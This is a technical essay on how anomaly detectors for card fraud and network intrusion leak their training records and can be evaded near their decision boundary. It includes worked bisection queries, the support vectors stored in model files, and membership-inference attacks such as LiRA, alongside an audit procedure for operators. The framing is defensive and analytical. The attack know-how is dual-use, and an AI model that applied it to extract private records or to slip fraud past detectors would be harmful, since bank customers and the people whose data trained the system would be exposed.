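# Training-data leakage and evasion at the decision boundary of anomaly detectors

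## Anomaly detectors, what attackers can see, and what they want

An anomaly detector is a model that flags inputs unlike its training data. Banks use them to check card payments, companies to monitor network traffic, and factories to find damaged parts. They suit problems where the bad cases are rare, varied or have not happened yet. A bank has millions of honest payments and comparatively few frauds, and next year's fraud may look nothing like last year's. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual approach, which is to learn a model of normal data and treat large departures from it as anomalies. A detector that learns only, or almost only, from normal examples is called a one-class classifier. Few operators can vouch for every record in a month of traffic, and an unnoticed attack in the training data distorts what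 the detector learns as normal.

### From a record to an alarm

Training starts with features, the numbers that represent each event. A network intrusion detection system watches traffic for signs of a break-in. It can inspect the contents of packets, but Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) explain in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that encryption and the volume of traffic have led many systems to use summaries of whole connections instead, such as how long a session lasted and how many bytes it carried. Card fraud systems use what Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, call raw and aggregated features. Raw features describe the payment itself, such as its amount and the merchant's country. The system computes aggregated features from earlier payments on the same card or at the same terminal. A fraudster with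 a stolen card can therefore choose the amount but usually cannot see the payment history that the system will compare it with.

The trained detector gives each new input an anomaly score, which is higher for more unusual inputs, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Inputs that score below the threshold make up the normal region. The decision boundary is the edge of this region, where the score equals the threshold.

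In Ruff and colleagues' probabilistic account, the ideal normal region is the smallest one that holds at least a share 1 − α of all normal data, where α is the false alarm rate the operator will tolerate. Nobody knows the true distribution of normal payments or traffic, so the operator estimates the region and the threshold from the available records. With 10,000 training flows and α set at 1%, for example, the operator can sort the flows by score and set the threshold so that 100 of them fall outside the region. A different sample would have given a somewhat different boundary, and this dependence on the sample makes leakage possible.

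A detector can raise a false alarm on a normal input, or it can miss an attack. A large enough ball around the data contains every normal record and so avoids false alarms, but it also contains many of the attacks. Designers therefore fix a tolerable false alarm rate and draw the boundary as tightly as that rate allows. Even a low rate can produce many false alarms. At 1%, a network with a million normal events a day produces 10,000 false alarms a day.

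The right balance depends on what happens after the alarm. Ruff and colleagues contrast two arrangements in fraud detection. In one, a fixed staff of analysts can investigate only so many alarms a day, so the operator wants as many real frauds as possible among the highest-scoring cases. In the other, the company automatically puts a hold on the card. False alarms then anger customers and cost revenue, so the operator tries to catch as much fraud as it can under a cap on false alarms. An automatic hold also lets the person using the card know that the alarm went off, whereas with an analysts' queue only the company sees the alarm and the ranking by score.

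### The main families of detector

The families differ in how they draw the normal region and in what remains in the model file after training. The second difference matters to anyone who plans to give the file away.

The one-class SVM (OC-SVM) and support vector data description (SVDD) are kernel methods. They compare records using a similarity function, the kernel, which implicitly maps each record into a richer feature space. In that space, the OC-SVM separates most of the training points from the origin, and SVDD encloses most of them in the smallest possible ball. The two methods are equivalent with the common Gaussian kernel. Both construct the boundary from a subset of the training records, called the support vectors.

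Density estimates model how densely normal data lie around each point and treat sparse regions as anomalous. A single Gaussian distribution summarizes the data as a mean and a covariance matrix. A kernel density estimate retains far more, because it places a small bump on every training record and averages the bumps, f(x) = (1/n) Σ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), where the xᵢ are the n training records and γ sets how narrow the bumps are. Computing f in this form requires the records themselves.

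Nearest-neighbour methods score an input by its distance to the closest training records. The local outlier factor refines this by comparing the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, so a point on the edge of a tight cluster can stand out even if it would look normal in a sparse one. Many of these methods have no training phase and compare each new input with the stored records.

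An isolation forest repeatedly cuts the data at random values of random features. Anomalies tend to end up alone after fewer cuts than normal records. *Critical Review for One-class Classification* (Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues, 2024) lists later variants that replace the straight cuts along one feature with slanted or curved ones.

An autoencoder is a neural network that typically compresses an input through a narrow layer and then tries to rebuild it. When trained on normal data, it rebuilds normal inputs well and unusual ones badly, so the gap between the input and its copy, called the reconstruction error, serves as the anomaly score. This error is unrelated to the reconstruction attack discussed below.

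No family of detectors is best on every dataset. Ruff and colleagues compared nine detectors on photographs of manufactured goods, using a ranking measure on which guessing scores 50 and a perfect detector scores 100. The kernel density estimate scored highest on wood, at 94.7, but only 34.8 on carpet, well below guessing. Network flows may behave differently from images, but the result suggests that an operator should test several families before choosing one. If two families detect about equally well, leakage is a fair reason to prefer one over the other.

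### What an attacker can see

To make a query, an attacker submits one input to the detector and sees its answer. Attackers can be grouped into three levels of access by how much of the answer they see.

An attacker with label-only access sees only whether the detector raised an alarm. In card fraud, a declined payment gives the attacker this information. Lunghi and colleagues model the fraud system as a function that returns 1 when it blocks the transaction and the card, and 0 otherwise. They also note that every payment a fraudster tries is both a query and an attack, whereas an attacker on an image classifier can try many variants before launching the real attack. When an intrusion detector is linked to a device that cuts off suspicious connections, an intruder who controls a machine inside the network and a server outside it can get the same kind of information by checking which connections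 arrive.

Score access means that the attacker sees the anomaly score. An analyst in the bank's fraud team has it if the alarms they review come with scores, and so would anyone who took over that analyst's account. In a network, an intruder gains score access by reaching a console or log in which the detector records its scores. Apruzzese and colleagues consider such a breach unlikely, because only the system's administrator can open those logs.

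White-box access means that the attacker has the model file and its parameters. A security team that publishes a trained traffic detector gives white-box access to everyone who downloads it. A bank that sends its fitted fraud model to a partner bank gives white-box access to the partner and to anyone who later breaks into the partner's systems. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "white-box" more broadly in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, to include knowledge of the training data. The narrower meaning is more useful for studying leakage, because an attacker who already has the training data has nothing left to infer about it.

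Many real attackers have less than any of this. A typical intrusion detector sends its alerts to a security administrator, so an intruder learns of an alarm only when somebody reacts to it. Each probe also puts odd traffic on a network that other defences are watching, so a careful intruder spreads the probes over days or weeks. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude from these constraints that the most realistic intruder has a partial idea of the features, gets no feedback and has no access to the training data. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) likewise rates an attacker as highly unlikely to gain knowledge of a detector that an organisation built for itself. The main exception is a commercial product, because an attacker can buy a copy and query it without limit in a private test network. However, the copy may not reveal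 its inner settings, and the victim may have configured its own differently.

Card fraudsters get more reliable feedback, but they lose cards to get it. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) outline a brute-force attack in which fraudsters compromise a number of cards, make many payments, accept that the bank will block some of the cards, and work out from the rest what the system treats as genuine. In the FRAUD-RLA paper, Lunghi and colleagues assume that fraudsters may know how the system builds its features but not the trained model's weights, which change over time.

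These judgements all concern outsiders trying to evade a guarded system. They give little reassurance to an operator who plans to give the model file to a customer or research partner, because the recipient has white-box access from the first day and can analyse the model for months. NIST adds that white-box access is worth studying even when it seems unrealistic, because it tests a system against the worst case.

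### What the attacker wants

Three attacker goals matter here. NIST classifies membership inference and reconstruction as privacy compromises, and evasion as an integrity violation, meaning that the attacker makes the system fail at its job.

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) posed the problem for an attacker who can only query the model. The attack is easy to score because the answer is yes or no, which is why it is a popular measure of leakage in general.

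In reconstruction, a more ambitious attack, the attacker starts without the records and tries to recover them from the detector. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (Barzilai, Margalit and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can work on kernel models, including kernel density estimates, with only score access, meaning the attacker sees just the numbers the model returns for chosen inputs.

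A useful detector has to reveal something about normal data, so not everything an attacker learns from it counts as a leak. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018) defines leakage as what an attacker can learn about the training data from a model but could not have inferred from other models trained on different data from the same source. For example, if a bank's detector accepts supermarket payments on Saturday mornings, this harms nobody's privacy, because any other bank's detector would accept them too. But if it accepts a payment of €4,137 to a jeweller at three in the morning only because one customer once made that payment, anyone who discovers that it does so has learned something about that customer.

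Evasion means changing a malicious input so that the detector accepts it. The intruder adds delays to the malware's connections until their durations look ordinary, or the fraudster settles on an amount that goes through. The attack must still work after the change, which rules out many inputs that the detector would accept.

Data leakage and evasion harm different people. Membership inference and reconstruction harm the customers, employees or firms whose records were used for training, most of whom never chose the detector or know that it exists. Evasion first harms whoever relied on the detector to raise an alarm. An operator sees the loss from a missed fraud in the month's accounts but may never hear about a leaked record, so it has more incentive to guard against evasion. The harm from leakage can also last longer, because retraining moves the decision boundary and can stop an evasion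 that worked last week, but it cannot undo the leak of a record that somebody has already recovered.

The severity of a leak depends on what the records contain. *Quantifying the Privacy Implications of High-Fidelity Synthetic Network Traffic* (Tran, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists what network traffic can reveal: IP and MAC addresses that point to particular devices and sometimes to their users, the websites people visit, the applications they run, and the layout of an organisation's network. The paper's experiments attacked models that generate artificial traffic, so their success rates do not carry over to detectors, but detectors are trained on the same kind of data. A detector trained on connection summaries with the addresses removed can leak less. Payment records contain amounts, merchants and times, and the aggregated features summarise a person's earlier spending.

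Membership in the training data is sometimes sensitive by itself. Shokri and colleagues tested their attack on models trained on hospital discharge records, where being in the data means the person was a patient. A detector trained on one private bank's payments has a milder version of this problem, because membership reveals who banks there. But learning that a connection summary from a large office was among millions in the training set may harm nobody. *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) takes the stricter view that learning anything about an individual record beyond the general patterns is a privacy violation. It also notes that NIST and the UK Information Commissioner's Office name membership inference as a breach of confidentiality.

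### Tight boundaries, leaks and evasion

Anyone who releases or runs a detector faces two questions. Does a boundary that fits the training data tightly leak more about those data, and does the leaked information help an attacker evade detection?

There is a plausible case for answering yes to both. A tight boundary improves detection, but it has to bend around individual records, especially isolated ones. In a kernel density estimate, for example, narrower bumps show more clearly where each record lies. A recovered record would also help an evader, because it is an example of something the detector probably accepts. Fraudsters and intruders already use mimicry, which means building attacks to resemble known normal data, and reconstruction could supply that data.

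The link between leakage and evasion is not certain, though. An evader needs only one accepted input that still does the damage, and a loose boundary leaves more of them. Tightening the boundary could therefore make evasion harder but leakage worse. A recovered payment may also be a poor template for fraud. The same amount at the same merchant can pass on one customer's card and fail on another's, because the two payments have different aggregated features, which the fraudster cannot see.

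## How training records fix the boundary

In some detectors, the boundary passes through training records. Suppose a detector uses only the size of a payment, in hundreds of euros, and accepts the smallest interval that contains all its training payments. If those payments are 2, 3, 5 and 9, it accepts anything from 2 to 9 inclusive and raises an alarm on the rest. Without the payment of 9, the interval would have been 2 to 5.

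An attacker with label-only access can find the upper end by bisection. Suppose they know the detector accepts 5 and rejects 21. They try 13, get an alarm, and conclude that the end lies between 5 and 13. Each query halves the gap, so ten queries shrink it from 16 to 16/2¹⁰ = 1/64. Because the end is a training value, the attacker now knows the largest training payment to within about €1.56. If payments came only in whole hundreds, four queries would give the exact amount. The queries don't reveal the payments of 3 and 5, because the interval would be [2, 9] with or without them.

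Real detectors usually leave some training records outside the boundary. They also use many features, and a kernel lets the boundary curve.

### The smallest ball around the data

SVDD extends the interval to any number of features. It looks for a centre c and a radius R that solve this problem:

minimise R² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every record i.

Here φ(xᵢ) is record xᵢ mapped into the feature space by the kernel, and ξᵢ is the amount by which its squared distance from the centre exceeds R². The constant C sets the penalty for leaving a record outside. When C is high, the ball encloses every record, but at a lower C it leaves out records that would make it much larger.

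The solution gives each record a weight αᵢ. Setting the derivatives of the problem to zero shows that the weights add up to 1, that no weight exceeds C, and that the centre is the weighted average c = Σ αᵢ φ(xᵢ). A further optimality condition, complementary slackness, says that a constraint with room to spare gets zero weight. Together these conditions tie a record's weight to its position:

| Position of the record | Weight αᵢ | Support vector? |
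|---|---|---|
| Inside the ball | 0 | No |
| On the surface | Between 0 and C | Yes, except in the rare case of weight 0 |
| Outside the ball | Exactly C | Yes |

With a high C, the payments of 2 and 9 each get a weight of ½, and those of 3 and 5 get 0. If C falls to 0.4, no weight can exceed 0.4, so two records are no longer enough to reach the required total of 1. The payments of 2 and 9 then get 0.4 each, the payment of 3 gets the remaining 0.2, and the centre moves to 5 with a radius of 2. The interval is now [3, 7]. Its lower end is still a training record, but its upper end is only the mirror image of 3 about the centre, so an attacker who found 7 by halving would be wrong to take it for a training record.

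### How many records the model file contains

The OC-SVM uses the same kind of weights. It computes

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − ρ,

where k is the kernel and ρ is a constant fitted in training. The value is positive inside the normal region, zero on the boundary and negative outside, so −f(x) serves as the anomaly score, with a threshold of 0. The cap on each weight is usually written 1/(νn), where n is the number of training records and ν is a setting between 0 and 1.

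This cap gives the OC-SVM its ν-property. With 1,000 records and ν = 0.05, no weight can exceed 1/50 and the weights must add up to 1, so at least 50 records have non-zero weight. Every record outside the boundary has the full weight of 1/50, so at most 50 can lie outside. In general, ν is a lower limit on the share of records that become support vectors and an upper limit on the share left outside.

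Software that evaluates f(x) in this form needs every record with non-zero weight, so it saves those records in the model file. scikit-learn's *OneClassSVM*, the reference page for a widely used Python implementation, lists the attributes of a fitted detector. `support_vectors_` holds the records, `support_` their row numbers in the training set, `dual_coef_` the weights, and `offset_` the constant ρ. The detector can also store the feature names. If the operator rescaled the features before training and ships the scaler with the model, the recipient can convert the records back into euros or seconds. The row numbers can also reveal roughly when a payment took place if the training file was in date order.

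The default value of ν in this library is 0.5, so a model fitted with the default stores at least half of its training data. In *Decomposing one-class support vector machine into an ensemble ...*, Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues (2026) trained an OC-SVM with the default settings on 86,672 records from a protein dataset. The training set took up 48.9 MB on disk and the fitted model 25 MB. Half of the records, with their weights and row numbers, would account for almost all of the model's size.

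The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) guidance *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI?* lists support vector machines and nearest-neighbour models as types that contain raw training data by design. Anyone who receives such a model has those records without having to attack it. If the records are personal data, the ICO treats handing over the model as a transfer of personal data.

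The records that end up in the file are the support vectors. Hussein and Anwar (2025), in *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine*, describe these as the data closest to the boundary and note that the method ignores all other data. Their description omits the records far outside the boundary, which are also support vectors and get the largest weight. An unnoticed fraud in the training data, or one customer's very odd purchase, is therefore among the records most likely to be in the file. Hayashi and colleagues call support vectors "the most abnormal training samples", which is more accurate when ν is small.

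In a small example on the scikit-learn page, an ordinary record becomes a support vector. The example fits a detector with ν = 0.5 to the values 0, 0.44, 0.45, 0.46 and 1, and prints their scores. Weights of 1, 0.5 and 1 on the values 0, 0.44 and 1, with zero on the other two, reproduce those scores. The library caps each weight at 1 and scales the weights to add up to νn, which is 2.5 here. The stray values 0 and 1 can carry only 2 of that total, so the remaining 0.5 falls on 0.44, which is in the tight middle cluster.

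Raising ν from 0.05 to 0.5 with 1,000 training records increases the minimum number of stored records from 50 to 500 and cuts the largest possible weight of any one record from 0.02 to 0.002. The model file then exposes more people, while each answer depends less on any one of them. An operator who keeps the file private and only answers queries may therefore prefer a different ν from one who publishes it, though the choice also affects detection.

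A smaller file can still expose the people most at risk. To speed up the OC-SVM, Hayashi and colleagues replaced it with a sum of kernels centred on the 200 records least similar to the average record. On the protein data, this cut the file from 25 MB to 220 KB. Across 27 datasets, the average detection score fell from 76.2 to 73.4 when the rarer class served as normal, and rose from 61.4 to 63.5 when the more common class did. The smaller file exposes far fewer records, but the method selects them for being unusual. Hayashi and colleagues also suggest that turning each record into its own small model could protect privacy, since models are harder to understand than data. This is doubtful, because each model computes k(x, xᵢ) − ρ from a stored copy of its record.

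### Many features and the width of the kernel

With several features, a plain ball reveals less about the training records to an attacker who can only query the detector. For example, a two-feature detector might have a circle of radius 5 around the origin as its boundary. Training records at (3, 4) and (−3, −4) would produce this circle, but so would records at (5, 0) and (−5, 0), or three records spaced evenly around it. If the detector left no training records outside the circle, an attacker who maps it knows that some records lie on it, but not where. In 20 dimensions, the ball is described by 21 numbers, 20 for its centre and one for its radius, however many records were used to fit it.

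A kernel can make the boundary far more revealing. The Gaussian kernel, k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), has the same shape as the bumps in a kernel density estimate, and a larger γ makes it narrower. In the example of the four payments, C is again high enough to leave none of them outside. At γ = 0.01, the kernel is wide compared with the gaps between the payments, and the detector stores only 2 and 9 and accepts [2, 9] as before. At γ = 1, it stores all four payments, and the normal region splits into three intervals, each with a training record on its edge. The detector then accepts payments from 2 to 3, an interval about 0.06 wide that ends at 5, and almost exactly 9.

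The narrow kernel also makes the detector prone to false alarms. Payments of 4 and 7 lie between training payments and may be normal, but both set off an alarm. As γ grows further, the normal region shrinks towards the training records. Few operators would keep such a detector once they saw its false alarm rate on new data. But a detector can be too narrow only in some regions, for example around a few customers whose payments resemble nobody else's, and an average false alarm rate may not reveal this.

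A narrow island of accepted values is much more useful for confirming a guess about the training data than for finding an unknown record. An attacker who already suspects that a payment of 9 was in the training data can submit it once and see it accepted, while 8.9 and 9.1 are both rejected. Without that suspicion, an attacker searching blindly is unlikely to find the island at 9.

At the other extreme, a very wide Gaussian kernel turns the OC-SVM into the plain ball. When γ is close to 0, k(x, xᵢ) is approximately 1 − γ‖x − xᵢ‖², so the weighted sum depends on x only through its distance from the weighted average of the records. Queries then reveal roughly a centre and a radius. But the model file still contains the support vectors, and by the ν-property there are at least νn of them at any kernel width. An operator who is content with a plain ball can avoid exposing them by releasing only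 the centre and the radius, which are enough for the calculation.

How much an attacker can learn about a training record outside the boundary depends on the attacker's access. With a fairly narrow Gaussian kernel, an isolated outside record adds a small bump to f(x) at its position, but not enough to lift f(x) above zero. An attacker with label-only access therefore gets an alarm there, as almost everywhere else nearby. An attacker with score access can see the anomaly score dip as queries approach the record, and Barzilai and colleagues have shown that scores from kernel models can be enough to recover training data. An attacker with white-box access can read the record from the model file.

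### Records that leave no trace

A record with zero weight contributes nothing to f(x). If the operator removes it and retrains with the same kernel and the same cap on each weight, the old weights still satisfy the optimality conditions for the remaining records. Because the problem is convex, the old solution is still optimal and the boundary stays where it was. No query can then show whether the record was in the training data. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about two-class SVMs, which separate two labelled groups. Nobody can tell a model trained with a record from one trained without it unless the record is a support vector in at least one of them.

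Removing a record and retraining with the usual software rarely leaves everything else fixed. The cap is 1/(νn), so with ν = 0.05, removing one of 1,000 records raises it from 0.02000 to 0.02002 unless the operator changes ν to 50/999. By default, scikit-learn also sets γ from the number of features and the variance of the training data, which changes when a record is removed. These changes are tiny, but a tester who compares detectors trained with and without a record should hold the cap and γ constant. Otherwise, the comparison will mix the record's own influence with the effects of those changes.

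The leakage therefore mainly affects unusual records, those on or outside the boundary. This is a problem for operators because the people behind such records, such as a customer who paid a jeweller at three in the morning, are often the easiest to identify.

A record with zero weight can also lose that protection when another record is deleted. In the four-payment example with a high C, the payment of 5 has zero weight only while the payment of 9 is present. If the customer who paid 9 asks the bank to delete their data and the bank retrains, the interval becomes [2, 5] and the payment of 5 sits on the boundary. Having many features also makes it easier for a record to be extreme. Tramèr and colleagues note that in high dimensions almost all points lie on the outer hull of the data. A customer can be average in spending, hours and location and still have an unusual combination of the three.

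An attacker who poisons the training data by adding records may be able to turn ordinary records into support vectors. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on two-class SVMs trained on 2,000 images of clothing, to which they added 200 mislabeled images. Averaged over five trials, the number of original images that were support vectors rose from 121 to 512 in a linear SVM and from 176 to 642 in an SVM with a polynomial kernel, which allows curved boundaries. An attacker who obtained the poisoned polynomial model could read about a third of the original training set from it.

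Those numbers do not carry over directly to anomaly detectors, because the attack flips labels and a one-class detector has none. The detector's weights also have a fixed total, so 200 strange records might take weight away from genuine ones and leave fewer genuine records in the file. The linear result is further limited because a linear SVM can compute its answers from a constant and one weight per feature. Scikit-learn makes these available, so an operator can export them without releasing any support vectors. With a Gaussian or polynomial kernel, the standard file contains the records, and removing them takes more work.

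### What other detectors keep

Nearest-neighbour detectors have no equivalent of the zero-weight record in their files, which hold the whole training set unless the operator thins out the stored records. Their answers can still fail to reveal some of those records. Tramèr and colleagues describe a nearest-neighbour classifier whose answers stay the same when a record is removed from the middle of a large cluster with the same label. The same can happen with a record in a dense cluster if an anomaly detector returns only alarms. If the detector returns distances, removing a record usually raises the score at that record's position, even when the record is an ordinary one.

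Some image detectors store features instead of images. PatchCore, a common detector for factory inspection, passes each image through a network already trained on other pictures and keeps descriptions of small patches in a memory bank. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) uses a version that divides each image into 784 patches and describes each patch with 1,536 numbers. The detector keeps 1% of the patches, or 470 for a set of 60 toothbrush images. It chooses them so that no training patch is far from a stored one, which tends to keep unusual patches because no other stored patch would be close to them.

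A patch description is harder to read than a payment record, but the bank can still link the detector to particular images. Abbas and colleagues let a simulated inspector correct false alarms by adding patches from the wrongly flagged image to the bank. When they tested the detector on those same images, memorisation pushed its detection score towards a perfect 1.0, so they measured the real gain on images the inspector had not reviewed. In a similar bank built from customer data, each correction would add information about another unusual customer. An explicit bank makes deletion easier because the operator can remove entries without retraining, as long as someone has tracked which record each entry came from.

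An isolation forest stores the features and values at which it cut the data, along with the number of training records in each final box. It draws the cut values at random from the range of the records it is dividing, so they are not training values, but a long series of cuts can still enclose a single record in a small box. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) addresses a similar risk in classifiers. Its software, SACRO-ML, checks models before they leave secure facilities for confidential research data. It can warn researchers who let a decision tree or random forest end in boxes with only one record, a default that Smith, Preen and colleagues consider risky. An isolation forest's random cuts follow the data less closely than a classifier's, but the method works by isolating single records, so an operator should check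 the small boxes before release.

Neural network detectors store weights instead of a list of records. Deep SVDD, for example, trains a network to map normal data into a small ball. The trained detector needs only the network's weights and the ball's centre and radius to score a new input, as *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) explains. *Neural quantum support vector data description for one-class classification* (2026) lists the memory needed for support vectors among the drawbacks of kernel SVDD that motivated the change to neural networks. An autoencoder likewise keeps only its weights, and nobody can read a payment record directly from either model's saved file.

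The network's weights still depend on the training data, but it is harder to tell which records affected them. With an OC-SVM, the operator can list the support vectors and see whose data the file contains. Training a network normally uses every record many times, and the file doesn't show which records had no effect. The operator has to test whether a particular payment affected the weights.

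## Testing whether a given record was in the training data

An operator auditing a detector knows which records it was trained on, so they can easily score a membership test. The operator plays the attacker, guesses whether each candidate record was in the training data, and checks the guesses against the training log. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a training record or a fresh record from the same source, and the attacker has to work out which it is.

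The test matters when attackers see only the detector's answers, or when the model file holds network weights instead of records.

### The audit in order

1. Choose the candidates, half of them from the training data and half that the detector never saw. Both halves should come from the same customers and the same months. Otherwise the test may only tell March from April.
2. Train reference models, some with each candidate and some without it. One set of models can serve every candidate. If the detector learned from 50,000 records, the operator can pool these with 50,000 unseen ones and train each reference model on a random half of the pool. Each candidate then appears in about half of the models, and each model has as much data as the real detector.
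3. Score every candidate with the real detector and with all the reference models. For each candidate, compare the real detector's score with the scores from models that had the record and from models that did not.
4. Flag the candidates whose scores look most like those of members. Report the true-positive rate, which is the share of members flagged, at a cut-off that flags very few non-members, for example 0.1% of them.

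The 0.1% in the last step is the membership test's false-positive rate, not the detector's. Carlini and colleagues explain why it should be low by comparing two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time on any user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but the first exposes some users while the second is practically useless. Average accuracy does not reflect this difference, and neither does the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member ranks above a randomly chosen non-member.

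Measuring a low false-positive rate requires many non-members. At a rate of 0.1%, about 50 of 50,000 non-members would be wrongly flagged, but only about one of 1,000, so chance would strongly affect an estimate from the smaller set.

It also helps to report the most unusual candidate records separately. If only a few dozen isolated customers are exposed, they will hardly change a rate averaged over 50,000 members.

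### A single cut-off for all records

The simplest test classifies a record as training data if its anomaly score falls below a cut-off. Training tends to lower the scores of the records it uses, so low scores should be more common among them. The attacker needs some way to choose the cut-off but doesn't need reference models.

Carlini and colleagues tried the equivalent test on an image classifier trained on 25,000 photographs, using the loss, which measures how badly the model's answer fits a record. The test was right 60% of the time on a set of images of which half had been in the training data. But of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the test rated most likely to have been in the training data, only 48% had been. None of the 1% with the highest loss had been. The test could therefore rule some images out, but it could not confirm that any particular image had been in the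 training data.

An anomaly detector is likely to have the same problem, because its score mainly reflects how common a record is. In a kernel density estimate fitted to 1,000 payments with the formula given earlier, an isolated payment in the training data has a density of about 0.001, all of it from its own bump. An unseen supermarket payment in a dense cluster might have a density of 0.3. A single cut-off would therefore rate the supermarket payment as more likely to be in the training data. Yet the isolated payment's density would be almost zero if the bank had left it out, so 0.001 is strong evidence that the bank included it.

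### The likelihood-ratio test

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in the same paper, makes a separate comparison for each record. It divides the likelihood of the observed score if the record was in the training data by the likelihood of that score if it was not. To estimate these likelihoods, LiRA fits one bell curve to the scores from reference models trained with the record and another to the scores from reference models trained without it.

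Suppose a bank's detector is an autoencoder, and a payment's margin is the alarm threshold minus the payment's anomaly score, so the margin is positive when the detector accepts the payment. For one candidate payment, the margins have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01 across reference models trained with it, and a mean of −0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.02 across those trained without it. The bank's real detector gives the payment a margin of 0.015.

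This margin is 0.5 standard deviations below the first mean and 2.25 above the second. With φ for the standard bell curve, the two densities are

φ(−0.5) / 0.01 ≈ 35.2 with the payment, and φ(2.25) / 0.02 ≈ 1.59 without it.

The likelihood ratio is 35.2 / 1.59, or about 22. The observed margin is therefore about 22 times as likely if the payment was in the training data as if it was not.

A ratio of 22 makes membership 22 times as likely as non-membership only if the two were equally likely beforehand. This holds in the operator's audit, where half of the candidates are members, so the ratio raises the probability of membership from 50% to 96%. An outside attacker may start from a much lower probability. If only 1 in 100 such payments was in the training data, the odds beforehand are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 22 gives odds of 22 to 99, which raises the probability from 1% to about 18%. An attacker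 who concluded that such a payment was in the training data would still be wrong about four times out of five.

No margin could confirm that this payment was in the training data. The ratio peaks at about 129, at a margin of 0.037, where the probability that the payment was included is only 57%. At larger margins the ratio falls, because the curve for models trained without the payment is wider and has the heavier tail. With a more isolated payment, whose curves would be further apart, the attacker could be nearly certain.

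Comparing each record with its own reference scores greatly improved detection on the image classifiers. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 reference models on each of two standard photograph collections, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, while the single cut-off on the loss found 0.0% on both.

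Bell curves may not fit an anomaly detector's raw scores well. Carlini and colleagues work with a classifier's confidence, which lies between 0 and 1 and bunches at the ends, so they first convert each confidence p to log(p/(1 − p)), which is roughly bell-shaped. A detector has no such confidence to convert. If its scores are reconstruction errors, they are often skewed, and taking their logarithm may help, but the tester should plot the scores to check that they are roughly bell-shaped before trusting a ratio from the far tail of a fitted curve.

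LiRA's full version is slow for an attacker who receives candidates one at a time, because the attacker must train new models on each one. An offline version uses only models trained without the candidate and flags scores that would be unusual for those models. In the example, about 1.2% of detectors trained without the payment would give it a margin of 0.015 or more. On the image classifiers, the offline version found at most a fifth fewer members than the full version at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

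Some attackers cannot train any models. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) calls an attack on a single deployed model, with no other models for comparison, the most realistic setting. This is plausible for fraud detection, where the operator has a large sample of a bank's payments but an outsider rarely does. An audit with reference models therefore measures what an attacker with such a sample could learn, and most outsiders will learn less.

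An outsider may not have the whole candidate record, because they usually cannot see a payment's aggregated features. *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* (2025) studies attackers who have only part of a record. It also describes an earlier attack by Tao and colleagues for cases where the attacker knows only a range of values, such as an amount between €4,000 and €4,500. The attack samples records from the range, runs an ordinary membership test on each, and combines the results.

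### Tests that see only alarms

With label-only access, the attacker can still submit the candidate record and see whether it sets off an alarm. In the worked example, 97.7% of detectors trained with the payment would accept it, compared with 6.7% of those trained without it. Acceptance alone therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 15. This raises the probability that the payment was in the training data from a prior of 1% to 13%, compared with 18% if the attacker knows the exact margin. Hiding the score would have protected this customer very little, because training on the payment usually moves it across the boundary. If both groups of detectors accept a payment, the attacker learns almost nothing from whether it sets off an alarm.

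Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, used an image's distance from the decision boundary as the membership signal. They altered each image little by little until the classifier changed its answer, and measured the distance by the size of the alteration. Members tended to lie further from the boundary than non-members. Carlini and colleagues describe another label-only attack, by Choquette-Choo and colleagues, that also queries the model with altered copies of the record being tested.

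Xu (2023), in *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance*, found two weaknesses in membership tests based on distance to the decision boundary. The usual search for the nearest boundary point starts from a random image, and when Xu repeated it ten times on the same images, only about half of the searches came close to the shortest distance. The earlier results also depended partly on misclassified images, which the attacks counted as non-members regardless of distance. That guess is often correct on an overfitted model. Xu instead tested only correctly classified images, and subtracted the distances of near neighbours, made by shifting the image one pixel, from the distance of the image itself. This keeps a record from looking like a member only because its whole neighbourhood is far from the boundary.

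All of this work concerns classifiers with several classes. Training rewards these classifiers for becoming more confident about each training image, which pushes the boundaries between classes away from those images. A one-class detector has no second class, and the training records that serve as support vectors in an OC-SVM or SVDD lie on the boundary or outside it.

This makes the distance rule fail on the earlier detector, which learned from payments of 2, 3, 5 and 9 and accepts anything from 2 to 9. The training payment of 9 is at distance 0 from the boundary, while an unseen payment of 5.5 is at distance 3.5, the largest possible. Under the rule that members lie further from the boundary, 5.5 is wrongly picked as the member. Xu's correction doesn't help either. With shifts of 0.1, and distances outside the boundary counted as negative, the payment of 9 has a relative distance of 0 and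 the unseen payment has 0.1.

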